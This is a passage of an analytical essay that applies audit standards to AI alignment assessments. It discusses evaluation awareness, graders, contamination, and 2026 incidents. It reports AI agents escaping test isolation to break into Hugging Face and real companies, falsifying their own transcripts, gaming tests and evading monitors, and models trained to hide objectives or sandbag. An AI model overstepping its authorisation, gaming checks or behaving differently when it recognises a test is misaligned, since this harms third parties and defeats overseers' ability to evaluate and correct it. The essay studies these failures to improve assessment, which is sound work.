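Under paragraph 24, the auditor tests each significant assumption. If the default probability is 3 per cent instead of 2, the provision rises from 8 million to 12 million. The increase is twice materiality, so an error of half a percentage point would be material. If the bank loses 50 per cent of each defaulted loan instead of 40, the provision rises to 10 million, and with both changes it rises to 15 million. The auditor would want to know where the 2 per cent came from. If the bank calculated it from five years of low unemployment, it needs a reason to think that next year will be similar.

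Some assumptions depend on what the company plans to do. The bank may expect to lose only 40 per cent because it intends to hold repossessed buildings until prices recover. The auditor then checks that the bank really intends to wait and is able to. Assumptions must also be consistent with those the company uses elsewhere. If the bank assumes 5 per cent unemployment in its loan model but 7 per cent in its budget, management has to explain the difference.

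Paragraph 25 covers the data. The auditor might compare a sample of loan records with the signed contracts, and check that every loan in the ledger was included in the model. A bank can also misinterpret accurate records. If a contract allows the borrower a three-month payment holiday, for example, a missed payment during those months is not a default. The auditor also checks that the data was not corrupted before or during the calculation. Moving records to a new computer system, for instance, might overwrite the date of each loan and make old loans look new.

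Banks sometimes adjust a model's output by hand and call the adjustment an overlay. Suppose management subtracts 3 million from the 8 million because it expects a government scheme to rescue some borrowers. The auditor would ask for evidence that the scheme exists, and would ask whether the 2 per cent default probability already allows for it. The overlay is larger than materiality, so it needs as much support as the model does.

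Finally, under paragraph 26, the auditor considers whether management understood the uncertainty and dealt with it properly. If a bank recorded 8 million without trying a default probability of 3 per cent, its management probably did not. Paragraph 27 then requires the auditor to ask management to do more, such as running the calculation with other assumptions, reconsidering its figure, or adding to its disclosures. If management's response is inadequate, the auditor develops a separate figure where practicable. The auditor must also consider whether this reveals a weakness in the bank's controls.

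### Taking an alignment assessment apart

An assessor can divide an alignment assessment into the same parts. The method usually combines simulated scenarios, interviews with the model, and examination of its internal computations. The data are the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. The main assumptions are that the scenarios resemble real use, that the graders score the transcripts accurately, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

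The choice of method should depend on the claim. Simulated scenarios suit a claim about how often a model does something. Interviews with the model are much weaker evidence, just as asking borrowers whether they intend to repay would be a poor way for a bank to set its default probability. Examining a model's internals can add information that transcripts leave out. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, though they might have looked like honest mistakes from the transcripts alone.

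Changes of method also matter. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests 19 days after releasing the model and added Astra's results on the new versions. An auditor would ask for results like these, from the same model on both versions, because they separate a change in the model from a change in the tests.

The assumption that test scenarios resemble real use is hard to support. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about settings other than those tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). OpenAI tried to make its testing more like real use with a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. These tasks should resemble work at OpenAI better than invented scenarios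 do, but they may not resemble work at a hospital or a school. A bank would have the same problem if it used mortgage defaults to predict defaults on small-business loans.

Developers can also adjust their results, much as banks use overlays. Suppose a grader flags 12 violations in 10,000 scenarios and the developer's staff dismiss all 12 because the scenarios were unrealistic. The published count of zero then depends entirely on those 12 decisions. If all 12 violations were real, the upper limit on the violation rate (calculated as explained below) would be about 0.19 per cent, more than six times the limit for zero violations. The assessor should therefore see the count before and after any exclusions, and read the excluded transcripts.

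A bank that revises its unemployment forecast for one group of loans has to consider the others, and an assessor can check an AI developer's risk ratings for similar consistency. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on its assessment that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk", and reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. When Anthropic later raised its risk rating for Fable 5.1 after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, an assessor would have asked whether the same incidents also changed the rating for Opus 5.

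### What 10,000 clean results establish

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent scenarios and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 0.03 per cent, the chance of a clean result would be about 5 per cent, so 0.03 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The true rate could well be lower, but the test cannot rule out a rate that would produce about 300 violations in a million similar uses.

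Serious incidents can be so rare that even a large test would probably miss them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which its models reached other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would find no such incidents about 81 per cent of the time.

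After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. When tested without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0 per cent. That is a very large improvement on this test, but the upper bound on Astra's true rate depends on the number of trials. It would be about 3 per cent after 100 trials and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

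These bounds all assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Suppose instead that it recognises nine tests in ten, and behaves well in those only because it recognises them. The assessor then learns nothing about ordinary use from those 9,000 scenarios. Only the other 1,000 are informative, so the upper bound rises from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent.

| Share of the 10,000 tests that the model recognises | Informative tests | 95% upper bound | Violations per million uses at that bound |
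|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| All | 0 | No useful bound | Unknown |

Even these figures may be too favourable. The scenarios that offer the strongest temptation to misbehave are often the most artificial, so a model may recognise those as tests and miss the mild ones. The 1,000 informative tests would then provide little evidence about the situations that matter most. The scenarios may not be independent either. If a developer makes 10,000 scenarios by changing the names and dates in 100 basic plots, and the model's behaviour depends on the plot, the effective sample is nearer 100.

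### How often models recognise tests

Nobody can yet fill in the first column of that table with confidence, but researchers have measured several related things. The most direct approach is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes an early benchmark of this kind, which Needham and colleagues built in 2025 from 1,000 transcripts drawn from 61 sources. Needham's team scored nine leading models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

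*EvalDetectBench* is a newer version with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Its designers asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. On a subset of the benchmarks, three of the most advanced models classified the material as a test more than 83 per cent of the time on average.

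None of these figures is the recognition rate in the table. An AUROC of 0.89 measures how well a model ranks pairs of transcripts, so it does not mean that the model recognises 89 per cent of tests. A model that can identify a test when asked may also fail to notice one unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) objects to the whole approach on this ground, because a later question cannot reveal whether the model recognised the test while answering. Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper bound on awareness because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

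Counting how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning gives a lower bound on how often they recognise a test. In the studies that Li and colleagues review, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of them.

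Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported more evaluation awareness in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Counting mentions of being evaluated might therefore miss more evaluation awareness in Astra than in Sol.

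The measurements can also be biased. Li and colleagues had six models generate transcripts imitating real use and then judge one another's. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Using questions chosen for one model on another also lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. Together these biases can be larger than the differences between the models being studied.

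### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would, in which case all 10,000 scenarios remain informative. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

Some studies find that thinking it is being tested has little effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who measured the "compliance gap", the difference in how readily a model goes along with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. The gap exceeded 1 per cent in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. The studies that *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reviews were all in English, which limits how far their findings generalise.

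Other researchers have found larger effects by directly altering a model's internal computations, a technique called steering. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering the representations linked to evaluation awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing these representations modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and had limited effects on other tests.

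These findings are compatible because editing what a model writes about a test may not change whether it has recognised the test, while steering acts directly on the model's computations. Steering gives an assessor more relevant evidence, but the results are harder to interpret. Anthropic pointed out that the model may wonder whether a request is a test as part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

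The assessor needs the share of tests in which recognising the test led the model to behave better. OpenAI has defined something close to this. It uses "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A count of oversight gaming would be a better figure for the table than a count of all remarks about tests, but it would still leave out cases where the model recognises a test without saying so.

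### Correcting for recognition

The simplest correction is to discard every scenario in which the model mentions that it may be in a test, and recalculate the bound from the rest. A developer can do this with transcripts it already has. The method fails when a model recognises a test without mentioning it, and the remaining scenarios may be the mild ones.

Alternatively, the developer can use steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, then run the tests again. But thezvi reports that steering made Opus 4.6 talk less about being tested without much affecting its unspoken awareness. Steering could also damage other abilities, such as spotting misuse. If misbehaviour rises after steering, the developer cannot be sure whether lower awareness or this damage caused it. Outside assessors often cannot use steering because it requires access to the model's internals.

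A third approach is to make tests from real conversations. Williams, Raymond and Carroll, writing on OpenAI's alignment blog in 2025, proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the new model write a replacement. Everything before that reply is authentic, but the earlier replies still carry the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, and the identity of the original model still explained between 8.4 and 11.3 per cent of the variation in scores. They recommend using real transcripts from the same family of models, which is difficult before a model's release. Otherwise, they suggest a statistical adjustment, which they describe as a pragmatic correction without known error bounds. The adjustment corrects the measurement of awareness but doesn't change the results of the safety tests.

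Researchers have also trained models to leave a visible mark whenever they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that adds type hints, a kind of label in computer code, during tests but not in real use. The mark lets researchers see each time the model recognises a test without saying so, and check whether their corrections work. It is unclear whether those corrections would work equally well on a commercial model, which leaves no such mark.

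### Why a loan book is different

Borrowers repay or default because of their customers, their health and their other debts. Most never learn that an auditor picked their loan, and knowing would not help them pay. Each extra loan therefore gives the auditor about as much information as the last, and a larger sample reliably narrows the estimate.

With an AI model, running more tests may not provide enough evidence, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the developer could run 100,000 scenarios to get 10,000 informative ones, at ten times the cost, but if it recognises all of them, extra scenarios won't help. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching.

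Auditors have some experience with subjects that react to being tested. Warehouse staff who know when an auditor is coming can borrow stock from another site, so auditors sometimes arrive unannounced. This works because the staff can't tell that a visit is coming. But any line of a test can contain clues that let a model recognize it as a test, and the developer may not know which clues the model uses.

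This means the comparison fails where it relies on sampling, but the checks on assumptions still apply. To an auditor, "the model behaves in tests as it does in use" would be a significant assumption with mixed evidence behind it and at least a tenfold effect on the result. In my bank example, the assumption that mattered most changed the provision by half. Auditors look for evidence against such an assumption, ask how the estimate would change if it were wrong, and expect management to disclose the answer.

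### Training on the test

A model can also pass a test without recognising that it is being tested, because its training has already taught it the answer. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 treats this separately from evaluation awareness. One heading states that there is little significant risk from contamination, where test material gets into training, or from Goodhart's Law, where a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it.

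If a bank adjusts its model until it fits the defaults of the past ten years, it cannot use those same years to show that the model predicts well, so it has to hold some data back. AI developers can do the same. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), half the prompts in each fixed set came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

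OpenAI's test of whether Astra exceeds its authorised target is harder to judge. OpenAI built the test in response to the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI also trained the model in response to that incident, the fall from 48 per cent to zero could reflect either a general improvement or one limited to similar situations. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which tests it had built after training and how this test related to training and to the incident. An assessor would also want the training records, to check for overlap with the test.

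Selecting a model version by its test results can make those results misleading, even if the developer never trained on the test scenarios. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions of a model, each with a true violation rate of 0.3 per cent, and releases one that passes 1,000 scenarios without a violation. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The developer could therefore publish a perfect score without having made any version safer. The assessor needs to know how many versions the developer tested, and should use new scenarios to test the final version.

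When training has contaminated a test in any of these ways, repeating the test doesn't help. The assessor should give its results no weight as evidence about behaviour elsewhere, just as an auditor would give no weight to a bank's records after finding that someone had rewritten them to match the forecast.

### AI models as graders

Few people could read 10,000 long transcripts, so developers commonly use an AI model to grade them. Under the definitions in ISA 540, the transcripts are data and the grades are assumptions, because a grade is an interpretation produced by a technique without a well-established theoretical basis. The developer therefore has to justify the grades.

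The closest counterpart in auditing to a developer's grader is a management's expert, such as a surveyor whom a company hires to value its buildings. ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to evaluate whether the expert's work is good enough to use. Under paragraph 30 of ISA 540, how much further checking they do depends on the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, on what the expert did, and on how well the auditor knows the field. An expert's assumptions become management's own once management uses them, and by the same reasoning a developer is responsible for its grader's mistakes.

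The assessor can test a grader's competence by giving it transcripts that people have already judged, including some with known violations. If the grader catches only half of the violations, the upper bound from 10,000 clean results doubles to 0.06 per cent. If the model being tested also recognises nine in ten tests as tests, the bound rises to 0.6 per cent. A grader that is given only the final answer, without the actions that led to it, may miss violations it could otherwise identify.

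A grader's accuracy can also vary between models. In the simulation with 54,000 tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the grader caught, say, 80 per cent of Sol's violations but only 40 per cent of Astra's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. OpenAI did find that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors, though largely in tests that instructed the model to do so. OpenAI's other tests also favoured Astra, but an assessor should still ask for the grader's accuracy on each model separately.

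Objectivity is a concern because the grader often comes from the same developer as the model it grades, and sometimes from the same model family. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested whether its models gave transcripts higher marks when told that Claude had written them. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. An older model, Haiku 4.5, showed measurable favouritism.

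That is good evidence against simple favouritism, but it does not rule out shared blind spots. If both models had learned to classify deleting a user's old files as harmless tidying, the grader would rate the deletion as harmless no matter who it was attributed to. The assessor could look for such errors by using graders from several developers and having people read a sample of the transcripts, especially those where the graders disagree.

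AI graders are easier to check than human experts in one respect. An assessor can have a grader judge the same case 500 times in an afternoon, changing one detail each time, but an auditor can't do this with a surveyor valuing a building. However, a grader has no professional licence to lose for poor work, as a surveyor usually does.

### When the developer has not dealt with the uncertainty

Under paragraph 26, an auditor would check whether a developer had worked out how much its result depends on these assumptions, and had told its readers. A developer that found no violations in 10,000 scenarios could report an upper bound on the violation rate of 0.03 per cent if the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, and 0.3 per cent if the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those only because it recognises them. The developer should also state how many scenarios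 it knows the model recognised as tests, and how accurate its grader is.

If the developer published only the zero, the assessor would follow paragraph 27 and ask for these calculations first. If the developer refused or could not produce them, the assessor would need to make its own estimate where possible. The assessor should also tell the developer's board that staff had published a safety result without checking how much it depended on the model not recognising the tests.

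## Checking the method against later events and planted faults

An assessor can examine every part of a developer's method and still not know whether it gives right answers. Checking that requires some cases where the right answer is known. An assessor can compare an old estimate with what happened later, or test the method on a case built to have a known answer, such as a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditors rely almost entirely on later events, while AI researchers can use both.

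### Looking back at earlier estimates

Under paragraph 14 of ISA 540, auditors must review how a company's earlier estimates turned out, or how management has since re-estimated them. This retrospective review is meant to find where this year's estimates may be wrong. According to the guidance in IAASA's edition, the review can reveal how well management's process worked, how uncertain this type of estimate is, and whether management may be biased. If outcomes take years to become known, auditors may look back over several periods.

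Suppose a company starts selling washing machines with a one-year warranty. At the end of each year, it records a provision for the repairs it expects to owe over the next twelve months.

| Year | Provision | Actual cost of repairs | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of the provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10m | 13m | 3m | 30% |
| 2 | 11m | 14m | 3m | 27% |
| 3 | 12m | 15m | 3m | 25% |

The company set aside too little in all three years. That alone is weak evidence of a systematic error, because if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, three shortfalls in a row would still happen one time in eight. The steady gap of 3 million is stronger evidence, because random errors would vary from year to year. It looks like a cost that the company keeps leaving out, such as engineers' travel. If management proposes 13 million for the fourth year, the auditor would expect something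 closer to 16 million and would ask what has changed.

Hindsight can't show whether any of the three provisions was unreasonable at the time. When management set the first provision, it had no earlier outcomes to learn from. If a rubber seal began to fail the following spring, nobody could have allowed for that in December, and 10 million may have been a good estimate. A year later, management knew that repairs had cost 13 million and still recorded only 11 million. By the third year it had seen two shortfalls of the same size, so it would need a very good reason for choosing 12 million.

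Paragraph 14 protects earlier judgements that were appropriate on the information available at the time. Under the guidance, however, a gap between estimate and outcome may be a misstatement if it comes from information that management had, or could reasonably have obtained, when it finalised the accounts. If repair staff had reported failing seals in November, even the first provision would be suspect. The auditor might then assess control risk as higher and look for stronger evidence about the new provision, because the company had the information and did not use it.

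### Evidence that arrives before the auditor signs

In a retrospective review, auditors test old estimates to learn about new ones. They can also test a new estimate directly against events that occur before they sign the audit report, such as the food company's settlement in February.

This kind of check only partly tests the warranty provision. If the company spends 2.7 million on repairs in January and February, and claims arrive evenly through the year, it is on course to spend 16.2 million. The caution in paragraph 21 about changed circumstances also applies here. If a hard frost in January burst hundreds of hoses, those two months would be a poor guide to the other ten.

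By the same reasoning, an assessor should prefer to wait after the developer makes its claim until people have used the model under supervision. Developers sometimes allow time for this. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when it gave a small group of trusted partners early access to its GPT-5.6 models, and published the full system card 13 days later. An assessor who waited for the full card could have taken into account anything that went wrong in between, although such a short period of limited access may not resemble a year of public use.

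### Estimates that nobody ever settles

Auditors can check estimates of warranty costs and insurance claims against what is eventually paid. They may never be able to check the fair value of a stake in a private company this way, because the stake has no market and the owner may never sell it. For such estimates, the guidance suggests that auditors look at assumptions whose outcomes can be observed. If the valuation assumed that the company would earn 5 million this year and it earned 2 million, the auditor has learned something about the valuation without a sale.

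Claims about propensities can be of either kind. A claim about how often a model does a specific thing can be checked against later events, as a warranty estimate can, if somebody counts the behaviour in real use. The claim that a model has no hidden goal would be proved false if the model acted on one, but no amount of good behaviour would prove it true. If the developer withdraws the model before it acts on such a goal, the claim will never be settled. An assessor of that claim is in much the same position as the auditor of the unsold stake, and has to check whichever parts of the claim do have outcomes.

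OpenAI has started to publish forecasts that could serve this purpose. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real conversations with GPT-5.5, using the reply-replacement method that Williams, Raymond and Carroll had proposed, and counted the violations. OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. To check the technique, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's actual record. The median error was a factor of 1.2, small enough for the forecasts to be useful for common violations, but errors were larger for rarer ones.

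OpenAI did not carry out the retrospective review. It had forecast violation rates for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but had since changed its method so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. An auditor would not be satisfied with that explanation, because nobody can test the accuracy of a forecaster who changes the method every year. OpenAI says it will prioritise making the comparison possible in future, which it could do by running the old method alongside the new one until the outcomes are known. Even then, the forecasts would cover only disallowed content, which is very different from sabotage or hidden goals.

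### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two sets of incidents in 2026 make it possible to review some claims about more serious propensities.

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on agents it meant to isolate from the internet and one another. The agents got out and worked together over several days to break into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to get a passing score on the test. Many had been attempting impossible tasks, and agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assignment.

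OpenAI identified two models in its technical report on the incident. An internal research model, which it had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI published the full GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July, the day after the agents first reached the internet. OpenAI reported in it that GPT-5.6 showed "a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent", though at low absolute rates. Responding to the preview, thezvi had already complained in *GPT-5.6* that Sol was too willing to override users' restrictions.

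The warning covered the right type of behaviour but the wrong conditions, because OpenAI had measured overreach in coding tasks. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Even if the low rate of overreach in ordinary coding was accurate, it may have been of little use for predicting what Sol would do when it could not succeed honestly.

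The card also said that, in capability testing, Sol had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. After the incident, OpenAI wrote that agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The two statements are compatible, since another model led the attack and hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries. But anyone who relied on the first statement would have underestimated the kind of attack Sol could take part in.

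The card described only the three models that OpenAI was releasing, so none of its claims covered the internal model. Accounting rules address a similar gap by requiring a parent company to include the subsidiaries it controls in its group accounts. A developer's report on harmful propensities should likewise cover the models the developer runs internally as well as those it sells.

An auditor would next ask what management knew. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving one another messages in a shared software service in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to similar activity, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or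 failed to act on. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Hindsight is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had some of this information six weeks before it published the card. The early signs mostly concerned training runs and the internal model, so they do not make OpenAI's statements about Sol unreasonable, but they do suggest a weak control. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board. An assessor of OpenAI's next model should rely less on the company's controls until tests show that they have improved, as the auditor would after finding that the repair staff's report had been ignored.

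OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks and the messages between agents, but its own later review of its training records makes the behaviour look less unexpected. The review found that cheating and attempts to probe systems that were out of bounds had both increased over the training runs behind the internal model. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for this behaviour. The records existed before the cybersecurity test began, so searching them beforehand could have revealed the tendency.

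### Anthropic's three incidents

The news about OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems in six of the runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

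| Model | What it did | Whether an earlier claim covered this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In all four of its runs, recognised that the target was real and continued | No. Anthropic's February heading, "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", concerned hidden goals, not overreach. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Partly. Anthropic's system card had reported reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. |
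| An internal test model | Attacked a real system, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Probably not. System cards accompany releases, so a purely internal model would not normally have one. |

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The first claim is persuasive for much of what happened, because the models had false information about where they were. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and the discovery did not make it stop in any of the four. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

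On this evidence, the incidents do not contradict Anthropic's claim about hidden goals, but they count against any claim that its models reliably stay within their boundaries. Anthropic points out that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight than the pattern because each model faced a different scenario. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating these incidents too.

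### How far a record carries over to a new model

The washing machine company's record is useful because next year's repairs will involve much the same machines. A new AI model is more like a new product from the same factory, so its predecessors' record is good evidence about the developer's tests, controls and candour, but weaker evidence about the model itself.

OpenAI made a similar point when agents running a different internal model gained access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI stressed that the two were distinct because they had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. This is a fair argument, but it would also make a related model's good record irrelevant, and developers often cite the good behaviour of earlier models as evidence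 for new ones.

The cause of a model's misbehaviour is a better guide than the model's name to whether its record applies to the next model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's proposed questions include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Suppose a model learned to probe forbidden systems because badly built training tasks rewarded it for doing so. Its record of misbehaviour is highly relevant to the next model if the developer reuses those tasks, but less relevant if the developer has repaired them. An assessor has to see the training records to know which is the case.

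A model's behavior also depends on its setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Tom's Guide concludes that the incidents do not establish how the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude will behave, which is correct for a claim about customers' use. But a claim about use inside the company would have to rest on the higher rate wherever staff run models without the normal setup, as OpenAI did in this test.

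### Why a clean record says little

At the end of any year, an insurer owes money for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. Counting only the claims received so far would understate what the insurer owes, so it adds an allowance based on how long claims usually take to arrive.

AI incidents can also take a long time to surface. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. For about three months, Anthropic's record in these tests would have looked clean. Gomez and colleagues put the time between major releases at roughly 110 days, so a developer could easily be writing the next model's system card before anybody knows the last model's full record.

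Rare behaviour may leave no trace for years. A clean record is therefore evidence only about behaviour that somebody searched for and could have found. Developers that cite a clean record should say what they looked for, how many records they searched, and how long after the events they did so.

The records themselves may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained small falsified passages. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which limits the damage. An auditor of a warranty provision does not face this problem, because the products cannot alter their own repair records.

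### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can train a harmful tendency into a model and see whether people who don't know about it can find it, instead of waiting for incidents. Accounting has very little like this. Auditors may run dummy transactions through a company's software to test a control, but nobody sets up companies with concealed liabilities and counts how many audit firms find them.

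This work with language models began with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of them found the hidden objective. It also describes a later trial by Taylor and colleagues, which used models that deliberately underperformed. In that trial, black-box access (being able to question a model but not look inside it) was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

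Trials with people are slow, and participants can't repeat them once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 different behaviours in copies of an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours ranged from mild ones, such as flattering the user, to more worrying ones, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger technique. These combinations gave 56 models.

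The investigator questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, some of which are shown here.

| What the investigator could use | Share of runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus results from an automated set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
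| Conversation, plus steering the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that generates many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

More evidence sometimes made the investigator worse. When it had results from the automated scenarios, it relied on them and asked fewer questions of its own. It became much better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) and much worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering towards honesty led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions. On average, tools for examining a model's internals helped only with the easiest group of models. This seems to conflict with the trial by Taylor and colleagues, but a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools.

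Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and in 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. A developer could therefore report either figure for the same investigator. On the second group of models, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

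Even the lower figure may be too high, because the investigator knew that every model had a fault and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The trial also provides no false-alarm rate, because none of the 56 models was clean. An assessor who reported a fault in every model would have a perfect detection rate even if they couldn't tell faulty models from clean ones.

### How precise a detection rate is

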